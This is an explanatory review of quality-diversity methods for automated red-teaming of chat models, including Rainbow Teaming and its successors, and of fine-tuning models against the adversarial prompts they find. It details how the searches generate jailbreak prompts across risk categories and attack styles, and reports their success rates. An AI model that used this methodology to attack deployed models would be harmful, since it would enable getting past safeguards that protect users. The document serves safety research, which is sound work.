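# Quality-diversity search for adversarial prompts, and fine-tuning language models against what it finds

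## Why search for many different failures, and how a grid of solutions does it

Quality-diversity search methods return many good solutions that differ in ways the user has chosen, instead of one best solution. They come from evolutionary computation, where researchers have used them to design robots and neural networks. Since 2024, researchers have also used them to find many different prompts that make a large language model misbehave, and to train the model against those prompts. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known method for doing this. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) reports that the method has since been used to test and improve Meta's Llama 3 models.

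### Red-teaming, refusals and fine-tuning

Red-teaming means looking for inputs that make a system misbehave, so that its makers can measure or fix the faults. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the practice to US military simulations of the 1960s that tried to anticipate Soviet threats. According to *STAR* (2024), red-teaming differs from ordinary use of an AI system in that the tester intends to get bad output.

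Developers train most chat models to refuse certain requests, such as help with a crime. They filter harmful text out of the training data, or they train the model further on safe responses to harmful prompts (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024, *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*). An adversarial prompt is an input that someone has written or searched for to get an unsafe or wrong answer anyway. The model under attack is called the target.

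The usual score for a set of attacks is the attack success rate, which is the share of tested prompts whose responses an evaluator (often another language model) calls unsafe. Papers differ in what they count. Samvelyan and colleagues count the prompts in their final collection, while *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts from a fixed list of harmful requests and counts the share for which the target produces a harmful response. The rate also depends on the number of attempts allowed. In an experiment in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), three trained attackers succeeded on 58% to 81% of requests at the first attempt, and on all of them within eight.

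Developers can use the successful prompts they find for supervised fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on pairs of an input and the output it should produce. Here, each pair is an adversarial prompt and a safe refusal. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) collected 1,024 attack prompts from each method they compared. They gave the target model each prompt with an instruction to refuse it, then trained the model to give the same refusal without the instruction.

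### Why rewarding success alone returns one attack many times

At first, people wrote the attacks. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, released 38,961 of them from Anthropic's early efforts. Human testers are slow and expensive, and Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had already shown how to automate the job. One language model writes test questions, the target model answers them, and a classifier labels each answer as offensive or not.

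Their target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. They first prompted Gopher for a list of questions to ask someone. Of half a million questions, 18,444 (3.7%) drew offensive replies. Then they trained the question-writing model by reinforcement learning, which makes a model's outputs more likely the more reward they receive. The reward rose with the classifier's confidence that the reply was offensive. The most successful version drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible" because it had learned to ask the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it.

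Perez and colleagues had tried to prevent this. Their training objective, which later work took over, has the form

maximise E[R(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the attacker's probability distribution over prompts, R(y) is the score of the target's response y, and π_ref is the distribution before training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty for that movement.

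Without the penalty, the objective is the average score. If one prompt succeeds 90% of the time and another 85%, moving any probability from the second to the first raises the average, so the optimal attacker never writes the second. With the penalty, Yun and colleagues give the optimum in closed form: π(x) is proportional to π_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β), where r(x) is the average score of prompt x. Suppose the untrained attacker writes the two prompts equally often. At β = 0.01, the optimal attacker writes the better one about 148 times as often. At β = 1, it writes them almost equally often, but it also writes a 90% prompt only about twice as often as a 10% prompt, so training has done very little to favor prompts that succeed more often.

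An intermediate value of β works in theory, but training does not reliably achieve the theoretical result. At β = 0.1, the two good prompts should differ by a factor of 1.65, and the poor one should fall behind by a factor of about 3,000. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) suggest that training falls short because it reinforces the first few prompts that work, and neither term of the objective rewards a new prompt over a repeat. When they raised β, they got more variety but significantly fewer successes.

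Newer models still have this problem. Tava alternated between training a 14-billion-parameter attacker and training its target, giving the attacker a reward of one for a success and zero otherwise. It measured variety as the average distance between the embeddings of attacks written for the same request. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and similar texts have embeddings that are close together. By the end of training, this distance had fallen by 37% to 39% in three runs, while success had risen. None of the untrained attacker's 20 successes wrapped the request in a story or a hypothetical, but 63% of 5,616 successes from late in training did.

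Part of the measured loss comes from length, since the attacks grew longer and long texts tend to measure as more similar. Comparing attacks of similar length reduces the loss to 28% to 32%. The most common framing made up 79% of the final successes in one run and 32% in another, so the narrowing looks real, but its severity depends a good deal on luck. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports a milder case, where an untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more varied than those of the best trained attackers. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) points out that even methods that train for variety can collapse in this way.

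Diversity matters for diagnosis, even when the attacks already work. To find out why their chatbot failed, Perez and colleagues sorted failing questions into 100 clusters. They learned that the chatbot went along with dubious premises and turned vulgar when questions touched on embarrassing moments. The 18,444 questions they sorted came from the untrained question-writer, which had a success rate of only 3.7%. A developer who had only the questions from the attacker with a 40% success rate would have learned mostly about failures on questions about invisibility.

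For training data the best evidence comes from Yun and colleagues. One of their attackers used REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm with no term for variety. Six of its prompts, printed as examples, are all wordings of a single question about getting into a secure network. The researchers fine-tuned four small target models on refusals to this attacker's prompts and then attacked them with prompts from several methods:

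| Source of the attack prompts | Blocked before fine-tuning | Blocked after fine-tuning on REINFORCE prompts |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 8% | about 100% |
| GFlowNet, which trains for variety | 3% | 63% |
| GFlowNet with Active Attacks, which also retrains the target along the way | 11% | 45% |

Narrow data helped more than one might expect. It still let through more than half of the attacks from the most varied source, and anyone who had tested only against the original attacker would have seen a nearly perfect defence. (A model that refused everything would also score 100% here, so these figures describe resistance and not usefulness.)

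Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect the same effect in their own work. During joint training with a target, their attacker came to use only a few framings. The success rate fell from 23.7% to 1.7% on WildGuardTest, a general set of harmful prompts, but only from 39.3% to 24.0% on a collection of "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks. They suggest that the narrow attacks may explain the smaller drop, but they did not test this by training against broader ones.

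### What quality-diversity search looks for

A natural repair is to pay the attacker a bonus for novelty, but then success and variety compete inside one sum and somebody has to set the exchange rate. Quality-diversity search changes the question instead. In the notation of Samvelyan and colleagues, let X be the space of all possible solutions, which here means all prompts. A fitness function f gives each solution x a number f(x), its quality. A descriptor function d maps each solution to a point d(x) in a feature space Z, whose axes are the features in which the user wants variety. An ordinary optimiser looks for the single x with the highest f(x). Quality-diversity search looks, for every z in Z, for

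x*(z) = the x with the highest f(x) among all x such that d(x) = z.

A feature such as length can take many values, so the user divides each axis into a manageable number of categories or intervals. This produces a grid, called the archive, with one cell for each combination. The best solution found so far for a cell is called its elite. Two features with ten categories each make 100 cells, and a third such feature makes 1,000. The search uses f only to compare solutions within a cell, so the user doesn't have to choose how to weigh success against variety. The user must decide before the search starts which kinds of variety count.

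### MAP-Elites, step by step

The simplest algorithm for filling such a grid is MAP-Elites, short for Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, set out. Their running example is robot design, where the algorithm looks for the fastest robot of each height and weight. It works like this:

1. Generate some random solutions and put each in the cell that matches its features. If two land in the same cell, keep the fitter.
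2. Pick a filled cell at random and take its elite as the parent.
3. Make a child by changing a copy of the parent at random, or by mixing two parents.
4. Measure the child's fitness f and its descriptor d.
5. If the child's cell is empty, put the child there. If the cell already has an elite, the child takes its place only if it is fitter. Otherwise throw the child away.
6. Go back to step 2 until the time or the computing budget runs out.

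The algorithm mutates a solution first and then determines the descriptor of the result. It has no target cell, because a list of features does not by itself supply a solution that has them. Mouret and Clune remark that if it did, one could go through the cells one by one and would not need the algorithm.

For example, suppose we want trivia questions that a language model gets wrong. The features are topic (geography or history) and length (short, meaning ten words or fewer, or long), which give a 2-by-2 grid. Fitness is the share of the model's sampled answers that are wrong. The values below are invented.

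| Step | Parent's cell | New question | Its cell | Fitness | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | none | Which is the highest mountain in Africa? | geography, short | 0.1 | fills the cell |
| Seed | none | Who was the first president of Finland? | history, short | 0.3 | fills the cell |
| 1 | geography, short | Which is the second-highest mountain in Africa? | geography, short | 0.4 | replaces the elite at 0.1 |
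| 2 | geography, short | Who was the second president of Finland? | history, short | 0.7 | replaces the elite at 0.3 |
| 3 | history, short | Who was president of Finland directly after Kaarlo Juho Ståhlberg, the country's first, left office in 1925? | history, long | 0.5 | fills the cell |
| 4 | history, long | Which mountain is the highest in Africa if one leaves out Kilimanjaro and all of its separate peaks? | geography, long | 0.6 | fills the cell |
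| 5 | geography, long | Which African mountain is highest after Kilimanjaro? | geography, short | 0.3 | loses to the elite at 0.4 |

After five iterations all four cells have an elite, so the archive's coverage, the share of filled cells, is 100%. Its QD-score, the sum of the elites' fitness values, is 2.2.

Iteration 2 shows how a solution can be a stepping stone, meaning that it leads to a better solution in another cell. Asking for second place first appeared in a geography question, where it was worth 0.4, and then produced a far better history question than the one already in the grid. The long geography question took an even less direct route, descending from the question about the African mountain through two questions about Finland.

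An ordinary genetic algorithm also mutates parents and keeps the fitter children, but all its solutions compete in one population. If it had kept only the best two questions at each step, it would now hold those scoring 0.7 and 0.6 and breed only from them. Mouret and Clune cite the researchers Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who compared this to racing butterflies and bacteria against bears and badgers, which would show little about how fast a butterfly can be. Novelty search ignores fitness and rewards a solution only for being unlike earlier ones, so an easy question on a new topic would do as well as a hard one. MAP-Elites still selects for fitness, but each solution competes only with others in the same cell.

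Mouret and Clune had some evidence that stepping stones matter outside toy examples. They evolved small neural networks for a pattern-recognition task, sorting them by connection cost and modularity, with 20 runs for each method. MAP-Elites filled more of the grid than a traditional evolutionary algorithm and also found better single networks, even though the traditional algorithm was searching only for the single best one. Most elites had parents from nearby cells, but the full ancestries of four randomly chosen elites often passed through distant parts of the grid. Four ancestries are a small sample, and Mouret and Clune called their paper a preliminary draft.

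Samvelyan and colleagues expected prompts to behave like neural networks in this respect, because a prompt that works for one kind of harm, such as planning a crime, may need only small changes to work for another, such as hacking.

Some cells may stay empty however long the search runs. Mouret and Clune give two possible causes, which look the same in the grid: either no solution with those features exists, or one exists but the search never produced it. Red-teamers face a similar ambiguity when a cell holds no successful prompt, since the target may resist that kind of attack, or the search may not have been good enough to find a prompt that works.

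## How Rainbow Teaming searches for prompts, and what it found

MAP-Elites needs a way to change solutions at random. This is easy for robots and neural networks, because one can add noise to the numbers that describe them. Samvelyan's thesis describes MADRID, a method that led directly to Rainbow Teaming. MADRID looks for situations in which TiZero, a program trained to play simulated football, plays badly. Its archive divides the pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball, and each mutation nudges the ball and the players by random amounts. It found situations in which TiZero misjudged the offside rule or scored own goals.

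Replacing letters or words in a prompt at random mostly produces nonsense, so Samvelyan and colleagues have a language model rewrite the prompts instead. They can also instruct the model to write a prompt that belongs in a particular cell, whereas MAP-Elites cannot target a cell.

### The grid and the models

The archive for safety testing has two features, risk category and attack style, with ten options each, which makes 100 cells. The risk category is the kind of harm, such as fraud, self-harm, terrorism or cybercrime. The attack style is the way the request is made, such as slang, misspellings, role play, a hypothetical, or an appeal to emotion or authority.

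Besides the target, each iteration uses a mutator model that rewrites prompts and a judge model that compares the target's responses to them. Samvelyan and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for both. They also used Llama Guard, which Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. A prompt's fitness is the probability that Llama Guard assigns to "unsafe" for the target's response. The search needs only the target's responses, not access to its internals.

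### One iteration, step by step

To start the archive, the mutator writes prompts for the risk categories from scratch and then rewrites them in the attack styles. After that, each iteration goes as follows:

1. Draw a parent from the archive, with the same chance for every stored prompt.
2. Draw a destination cell other than the parent's, favouring cells with low fitness.
3. Have the mutator rewrite the parent to fit the destination's risk category, and then rewrite the result to fit its attack style.
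4. Measure how much the new prompt overlaps with its parent, using a score called BLEU. Unless the score is below 0.6, throw the new prompt away.
5. Send the new prompt to the target and record the response.
6. If the destination cell is empty, store the prompt there. If it has an elite, show the judge the new response and the elite's stored response, and ask which is more unsafe. Ask several times, swapping the order, and take the majority vote.
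7. If the new prompt wins, it replaces the elite. Otherwise throw it away.

The same procedure works for trivia questions that a model gets wrong. In an invented example, the features are topic and question word, the parent is "Where is the second-highest mountain in Africa?", and the search has picked the cell for entertainment and "who" for the new question. The mutator first changes the topic and gets "Where did the second Academy Awards take place?" Then it changes the question word and gets "Who won Best Actor at the second Academy Awards?" If the target answers Emil Jannings, who won at the first ceremony (Warner Baxter won at the second), the question goes into that cell. The method relies on the rewrites keeping what made the parent hard, which here was asking for second place.

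### Why the search chooses the cell first

Samvelyan and colleagues give three reasons for choosing the cell in advance. They don't need a classifier to sort new prompts into cells, which could make mistakes. Without a chosen cell, the mutator might produce mostly some kinds of prompt and miss whole categories. The search can also skip cells that already hold an effective prompt.

The disadvantage is that a cell's label describes the prompt the mutator was instructed to write, and the search never checks whether the result matches. A prompt in the cell for fraud and slang may contain little slang or have little to do with fraud.

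Mouret and Clune said MAP-Elites would be unnecessary if there were a way to produce a solution for any chosen cell on request. A language model also comes fairly close to providing this, since one could ask it for a fraud prompt in slang, then a fraud prompt with misspellings, and so on through the grid. Samvelyan's team tested whether the archive still helps, as described below.

### How strongly the search favours weak cells

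Pala, Toh and colleagues (2025), in *Ferret*, a faster variant of Rainbow Teaming, write the rule for drawing the destination as

p(z) = exp((1 − F(z))/T) / Σ exp((1 − F(z′))/T),

where F(z) is the fitness of the prompt in cell z and the sum runs over all cells z′. The temperature T controls how strong the preference is. At a very high temperature all cells are about equally likely, and at a very low one the weakest cell gets nearly every draw.

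Samvelyan and colleagues set T to 0.1, which is low. A cell with fitness 0.2 has weight exp(8), or about 2,981, and a cell with fitness 0.9 has weight exp(1), or about 2.7. The weaker cell is therefore about 1,100 times as likely to come up. For a grid of only four cells, the chances would be:

| Fitness of the cell | Chance at T = 0.1 | Chance at T = 1 | Chance at T = 0.1 with the sign reversed |
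|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 95.1% | 37.2% | 0.02% |
| 0.5 | 4.7% | 27.6% | 0.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.09% | 18.5% | 26.8% |
| 1.0 | 0.03% | 16.7% | 72.7% |

The last column is there because the pseudocode in the Rainbow Teaming paper has exp(F(z)/T), without a minus sign, beside a comment that this favours cells with low fitness. It does the opposite. Samvelyan's thesis has the same formula. This looks like a slip in the write-up, since the prose in both places describes a preference for low fitness, but anyone who implements the method from the pseudocode should reverse the sign. (The "1 −" in the *Ferret* version is harmless. It multiplies every weight by the same constant, which cancels.)

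Such a low temperature has a large effect late in a run. Suppose 92 cells have reached a fitness of 1 and eight are stuck at 0. Each stuck cell then has about 22,000 times the weight of a finished one, and the eight together receive 99.95% of the draws. This is sensible if the search will eventually find successful prompts for those cells. But if the target resists those attacks, or the mutator cannot write them, the search still spends nearly all its remaining time on the stuck cells.

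The parent, however, is chosen from the whole archive with equal probability. So a prompt that worked in one cell has many chances to be adapted for cells where nothing has worked.

### The filter against copies, and the judge

The BLEU filter is meant to prevent the grid from filling up with near-copies of one good prompt, which could happen if the mutator satisfied its instructions by changing very little. BLEU comes from machine translation, where it measures how closely a translation matches a reference. Standard BLEU takes the share of single words in the new text that also occur in the old one, does the same for sequences of two, three and four words, and combines the four shares in a geometric mean. It also penalizes texts shorter than the reference.

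Take the mountain question again and change "second-highest" to "third-highest". Counting the question mark as a word, seven of the eight words match, along with five of the seven two-word sequences, three of the six three-word sequences and one of the five four-word sequences. The score is

(7/8 × 5/7 × 3/6 × 1/5)^(1/4) = 0.5,

so this near-copy would pass. Changing one word in the middle of a 20-word prompt gives about 0.86, and the filter would reject that. The filter is thus a good deal more lenient with short prompts than with long ones. It threw out about 24% of the rewritten prompts in the safety experiments, according to Samvelyan. It also compares a prompt only with its parent, so two children of the same parent can still resemble each other.

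The prompts that remain go to the target, and the judge decides whether they enter the archive. In the safety experiments, the judge is given only the two responses, not the prompts. It is told that offensive language, incitement and step-by-step directions for a crime make a response worse, and that refusals or explanations of why a request is harmful make it better. It compares the responses twice in each order, because language models choosing between two texts often favor one position. A judge that always picked the first response would vote twice for each side, so the new prompt would not have a majority.

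Samvelyan and colleagues used a judge to compare responses, rather than keeping the prompt with the higher Llama Guard score, for two reasons. Earlier research had found that language models agree with people more often when they compare two responses than when they grade one. A score also has a maximum, and no prompt can beat one that has reached it. With comparisons, as they point out on the project's website, the search can keep replacing bad responses with worse ones after every cell is full. They also tested a version that used the score alone, and the version with the judge did better by GPT-4's rating.

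One weakness is that the search compares the response to a new prompt with a stored response to the cell's elite. A target that samples its answers may give a harmful reply to a prompt once and refuse the next nine times. If the harmful reply came during the search, it stays on record, and new prompts have to beat it.

### Attacks on four chat models

The main experiment targeted four small models from 2023 and 2024: Meta's Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, Mistral 7B, and Vicuna 7B v1.5, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2. Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search three times on each model, with 2,000 iterations per run, and had GPT-4 rate each response as safe or unsafe. Each final archive held 100 prompts. About 92% of them succeeded against the two Llama models, and 98% against Mistral and Vicuna.

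The search did not use GPT-4, so the attacks could not adapt to its weaknesses as an evaluator. Llama Guard gave similar ratings (95% for Llama 2-chat 7B), but it is less independent because the search used its scores to help choose the destination cells.

Larger models were no better at resisting the attacks, and the search reached a success rate of at least 90% against each of the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama 2-chat. A system prompt, which is a standing instruction that the target reads before the user's message, did help. Llama 2's original system prompt, which stressed both safety and helpfulness, lowered the success rate against the 7B model from 92% to 51% by GPT-4's rating, and from 95% to 74% by Llama Guard's. Meta had dropped this prompt because it led the model to refuse too many harmless requests. An instruction to be as helpful as possible, with no mention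 of safety, also lowered the success rate a little, to 82% by GPT-4's rating and 93% by Llama Guard's.

Samvelyan and colleagues withheld the mutator's instructions to prevent misuse, so their work can't be repeated exactly. But Pala and colleagues reimplemented Rainbow Teaming with the much smaller Mistral 7B as mutator and judge, and reached success rates of 92% on Llama 2-chat 7B and 90% on Llama 3-Instruct 8B, as rated by GPT-4. (The rates were much lower when rated by Llama Guard 2, which also checks that a response shows the intended kind of harm.) The high success rates therefore don't seem to depend on the original instructions or on a 70-billion-parameter attacker. Kwon and colleagues still used the method for comparison in 2026.

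### Whether the archive helps

To find out whether the archive matters, Samvelyan and colleagues removed parts of the method and attacked Llama 2-chat 7B again. In the version they call "No Stepping Stones", the mutator has no parent prompt to work from, so it writes each prompt for the destination cell from scratch, as it did the starting prompts. This tests Mouret and Clune's remark. The full method had a higher success rate, so a language model that can write prompts on request still does better when it starts from one that already works.

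In the other version, "Same Cell Mutations", the mutator does receive a parent prompt, but only the one already in the destination cell. Each cell therefore improves without using prompts from other cells. This version also did worse than the full method, as one would expect if prompts that work for one harm or style are good starting points for another.

I put less weight on this second comparison, because restricting the search to one cell may change more than the source of the parent. The full method picks parents uniformly but strongly favors weak cells as destinations. If the parent's cell is also the destination, only one of those rules can apply. If it was the uniform rule, the restricted search lost the preference for weak cells as well as access to other cells. The BLEU filter may also have rejected more candidates, since a prompt rewritten to fit features it already has is likely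 to change little. Both comparisons cover a single target and appear only as curves, without exact figures.

The archive in the trivia experiment has 400 combinations of three features: ten topics, four question words (who, what, when and where) and ten length intervals spanning 24 to 96 characters. The search began with 256 questions from TriviaQA, an existing collection, and ran for 1,000 iterations against Llama 2-chat 7B.

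Wrong answers to two different questions are hard to compare, so here the judge compared two answers to the same question, one from the target and one from an oracle, Llama 2-chat 70B. If the judge found the question factual and objective, and the oracle's answer better, the question entered the archive with a fitness of 1. If a question failed this test but its cell was empty, it entered with a fitness of 0.1 so that it could serve as a parent for later questions. The search discarded all other failures.

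| | Rainbow Teaming | New questions from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage (share of cells filled) | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Mean fitness | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Self-BLEU (lower means more varied) | 0.50 | 0.60 |

These are averages over three runs, and the fitness and coverage figures varied by about 0.01 between runs. Self-BLEU uses the BLEU score to measure how much the questions in one archive overlap.

Coverage is the least informative row, because almost any question can fill an empty cell. The version without stepping stones mostly missed cells for short questions. Shortening an existing question is presumably easier than writing a new one in 30 characters, so some of the benefit of starting from a parent question is unrelated to finding the target's mistakes.

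Mean fitness is more useful. Every stored question scores either 1 or 0.1, so, assuming the mean leaves out empty cells, a mean of 0.91 implies that 90% of the filled cells held a successful question, and 0.79 implies 77%. Multiplying these percentages by coverage shows that Rainbow Teaming found a successful question for about 87% of the grid, against 69% for the version that started from scratch. The archive clearly helped here, although most of the successes were achievable without it.

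One successful question asked for the name of the ship in *Moby-Dick*. The target answered "USS Enterprise" and the oracle answered "Pequod". Another asked where somebody first proposed a famous equation about gravity. The target answered "Galileo" and the oracle answered "Cambridge". This question is somewhat muddled, but it counts as a success because a place is a better answer to "where" than a person. The archive therefore collects questions on which the small model does worse than the large one, and misses those that both get equally wrong.

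Samvelyan and colleagues built a third kind of archive, for cybersecurity, whose two features were cyberattack tactic and prompt length.

### Finding a prompt for one particular request

In the main experiment, the search could vary the request. For example, any request that drew an unsafe response about fraud could fill a fraud cell, so the search could settle on whichever requests the target handled worst. An attacker who wants help with one specific thing can't switch to a different request in this way.

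Samvelyan and colleagues tested this harder case on JailbreakBench, a benchmark of 100 specific harmful behaviours. They replaced the ten risk categories with these behaviours and kept the ten attack styles, which gave 1,000 prompts. For comparison they used PAIR, a method Patrick Chao and colleagues published in 2023. PAIR has a language model write an attack for one stated behaviour and revise it over several attempts. It keeps no archive, so it can't reuse an attack that worked for one behaviour when it moves on to the next.

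The researchers compared Rainbow Teaming with published results for PAIR, in which the model Mixtral wrote the attacks, and with a new PAIR run that used the same mutator as Rainbow Teaming. For Rainbow Teaming and the new PAIR run, they collected four responses to each prompt and counted the prompt as successful if any was harmful.

| | PAIR, published results | PAIR with Rainbow Teaming's mutator | Rainbow Teaming |
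|---|---|---|---|
| Final prompts | not given | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Successes by JailbreakBench's classifier | 4 behaviours | 1 prompt, 1 behaviour | 8 prompts, 7 behaviours |
| Successes by Llama Guard | not given | 14 prompts, 11 behaviours | 66 prompts, 41 behaviours |
| Self-BLEU | not given | 0.74 | 0.51 |

Rainbow Teaming did better on every measure, and the second column shows that a better mutator doesn't explain the difference. But Rainbow Teaming also used more computing, and the comparison doesn't show how much that contributed. Rainbow Teaming used batches of 64 prompts in this experiment, so its first 32 iterations alone would have produced 2,048 candidates, more than all the final prompts in the PAIR run. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs far more computing than simpler ones such as PAIR.

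I think Rainbow Teaming's low absolute scores on this benchmark matter more than its win over PAIR. Fewer than 1% of its prompts succeeded according to the benchmark's own classifier, and the successes covered only seven of the 100 behaviours. Llama Guard classified more of the prompts as successful, but still only 6.6%, covering 41 behaviours. In the main experiment, the same method filled a grid of broad categories with prompts that succeeded more than 90% of the time. The evaluators differ, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but a gap this large suggests that much of the success in the main experiment came from letting the method choose the request. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the search is unlikely to produce a prompt for one specific behaviour, and add that this makes the method less attractive to people who would misuse it.

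PAIR needs someone to write down every behaviour, so the human work grows with the number of prompts. Rainbow Teaming needs two lists of categories and some handwritten examples for each attack style, and an eleventh attack style would add ten cells.

### What a run costs, and what its success rate means

Each iteration takes seven calls: two to the mutator (one per feature), one to the target and four to the judge. Over 2,000 iterations that makes 14,000 calls, each handling a whole batch of prompts. If one judge call were enough for a reliable verdict, the total would fall to 8,000. Samvelyan and colleagues used a cluster of A100 chips, with between 128 and 256 available during the project, and a run typically took around two days.

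The search produces an archive of only 100 prompts, because each cell keeps just one. *RainbowPlus* (2025) criticises this limit and stores several prompts per cell instead. An easier remedy is to also save the archive at earlier points in the run, which Samvelyan and colleagues think could yield about ten times as many prompts.

The cost also helps in reading the success rate. The paper gives a batch size of 16 in one place and 32 in another. Even at 16, a run produces 32,000 candidates, and about 24,300 remain after the BLEU filter. That is 243 attempts for each cell on average. Suppose a target resisted 99% of attempts, and suppose the attempts were independent and evenly spread over the grid. The chance of at least one success in a given cell would be

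1 − 0.99^243 ≈ 0.91.

So a model that failed once in a hundred attempts could end up with an archive in which nine out of ten prompts succeed. The calculation shows only that a 92% success rate in the archive is compatible with a low failure rate per attempt. Real attempts are neither independent nor evenly spread, and the 1% is not an estimate for Llama 2.

A search against a fixed model can therefore show that failures exist, and for which combinations of harm and style it found them. This is often enough for a developer, because a prompt that reliably gets help with a crime is worth fixing against however rare it is, and people who share working attacks can make a rare prompt common. But the developer can't infer from the rate how often ordinary users will see an unsafe response. That would require a sample of the prompts people actually send, whereas the prompts in the archive were selected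 because they worked. Similarly, Llama 2-chat 7B failed on about 90% of the questions in the trivia archive, which is not an estimate of its error rate on trivia in general.

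## Later versions of the search, and attackers trained for diversity

Rainbow Teaming writes one new prompt at a time for the chosen cell, discards every elite it replaces, and ends with one prompt per cell. Some later methods change each of these steps, while others drop the grid or train a model to write the attacks.

### Ruby Teaming: a memory for each cell

In Rainbow Teaming, the mutator rewrites a parent without information about what has already worked in the destination cell. *Ruby Teaming* (Toh, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2024) gives each cell a memory of the last three prompts that won a place there. Whenever a prompt wins a place, another model uses the prompt and the target's response to write a short critique of how well the prompt drew out the intended harm. The mutator receives the three prompts and their critiques when it rewrites a new prompt to fit the attack style.

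In a trivia archive, the memory for short geography questions might hold the question about Africa's second-highest mountain, with a note that the model named the highest instead. A mutator given this entry could write a question about the second-longest river.

Toh and colleagues attacked Llama 2-chat 7B on a grid of 11 risk categories and ten attack styles, with Mistral 7B in every other role. A prompt succeeded only if Llama Guard 2 classified the response as harmful in the cell's risk category. Ruby Teaming's prompts succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 54% for the researchers' own version of Rainbow Teaming.

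Two of the 11 categories, privacy and specialized advice (financial, medical or legal), account for 59% of the gain. Each category has only ten prompts, and the scores are noisy. The same three researchers and Pala reran the baseline for *Ferret* with nearly the same set-up, and it scored 50% on specialized advice instead of 0%. Its overall rate was 49%, close to the earlier 54%. The 20-point gain is therefore probably real, but the figures for single categories are unreliable.

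The test of memory size is also hard to interpret. After 1,000 iterations the success rate was 62% with two remembered prompts, 65% with three and 49% with four. It isn't obvious why a fourth prompt should lower the success rate by 16 points, and Toh and colleagues give only one figure for each size, so chance may explain much of the drop. They also didn't test the memory without the critiques, so it's unclear which of the two helps.

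### Ferret: several candidates, a filter and a reward model

In Ferret, the mutator writes five candidates per iteration. After the target responds, Llama Guard 2 sorts the candidates by risk category, and the search drops those that don't belong in the destination cell. A reward model, which is a language model trained to output a score, then rates the rest. The best candidate replaces the elite if it scores higher.

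To train the reward model, Pala and colleagues ran Rainbow Teaming with five candidates per iteration and ranked them with the existing elite from most to least harmful. Each pair of neighbours in the ranking became a training example. Each ranking of six prompts gave five pairs, so the 24,000 pairs they collected correspond to about 4,800 iterations.

The researchers also tested Rainbow Teaming with the category filter as its only addition, which separates the filter's effect from the rest. These are the success rates by Llama Guard 2:

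| Target | Rainbow Teaming | With the filter | Ferret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat 7B | 49% | 89% | 95% |
| Llama 2-chat 13B | 66% | 87% | 94% |
| Llama 3-Instruct 8B | 60% | 92% | 94% |

Most of the improvement comes from the filter. That is less impressive than it looks, because the same classifier does the filtering and the scoring. (GPT-4, which ignored the categories, gave the filtered prompts lower ratings than the unfiltered ones.)

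The extra candidates and the reward model mainly save time. Pala and colleagues measured how many minutes each search took to reach a given success rate, using Rainbow Teaming with the filter as the baseline:

| Evaluator | Success rate reached | Rainbow Teaming with filter | Ferret | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 75% | 202 | 112 | 45% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 80% | 226 | 136 | 40% |
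| Llama Guard 2 | 85% | 257 | 234 | 9% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 90% | 352 | 299 | 15% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 176 | 73 | 58% |
| GPT-4 | 70% | 220 | 156 | 29% |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 308 | 221 | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | 440 | 416 | 5% |

Ferret is much faster at first, but the advantage shrinks as the archive fills with successful prompts. The times also leave out the work of building the reward model. Collecting its training data alone took more than twice the 2,000 iterations of an ordinary run, so Ferret saves time overall only if one reward model serves several searches. Ferret also needs a good reward model. With one of half a billion parameters, it peaked at 84%, below the 89% that the filter achieved alone.

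Pala and colleagues also tried the finished archives on other models. They report average success rates of 51% for Ferret, 47% for Rainbow Teaming with the filter and 35% without it, but these averages include the models that the searches originally attacked. Without those models, the averages are about 43%, 39% and 31%, so on average well over half of the prompts fail on a model they weren't written for.

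### RainbowPlus: many prompts per cell

Ruby Teaming and Ferret still produce only about a hundred prompts. To get more, Toh and colleagues had GPT-4 reword their 81 successful prompts. This produced 271 more, and 61% of those succeeded. *RainbowPlus* changes the archive instead. The mutator writes 20 candidates per iteration, and a small version of Llama Guard 3 estimates the probability that each response is unsafe. The search adds every candidate that scores above 0.6 to the cell, without removing any prompts already there. It also picks destination cells uniformly, without favouring weak ones.

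The paper gives a mathematical argument for scoring candidates separately. Suppose there are N cells with one prompt each, and the search is to add M more to every cell. If a new prompt must beat each prompt already in its cell, the first addition takes one comparison, the second takes two, and the last takes M. The total is

N · (1 + 2 + … + M) = N · M(M + 1)/2,

which grows with the square of M. Scoring each candidate once takes only N · M evaluations. For 100 cells and 100 additions per cell, that means 10,000 evaluations instead of 505,000 comparisons.

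The arithmetic is correct, but the quadratic cost applies to a hypothetical version of Rainbow Teaming that keeps many prompts per cell. The real Rainbow Teaming compares each new prompt with one elite, so its cost also grows in proportion to the number of candidates. Even the hypothetical version would need only one comparison per candidate, with the newest prompt in the cell, unless the judge's preferences are circular. Each prompt it admits has beaten all the earlier ones, so a candidate that beats the newest should beat the rest too.

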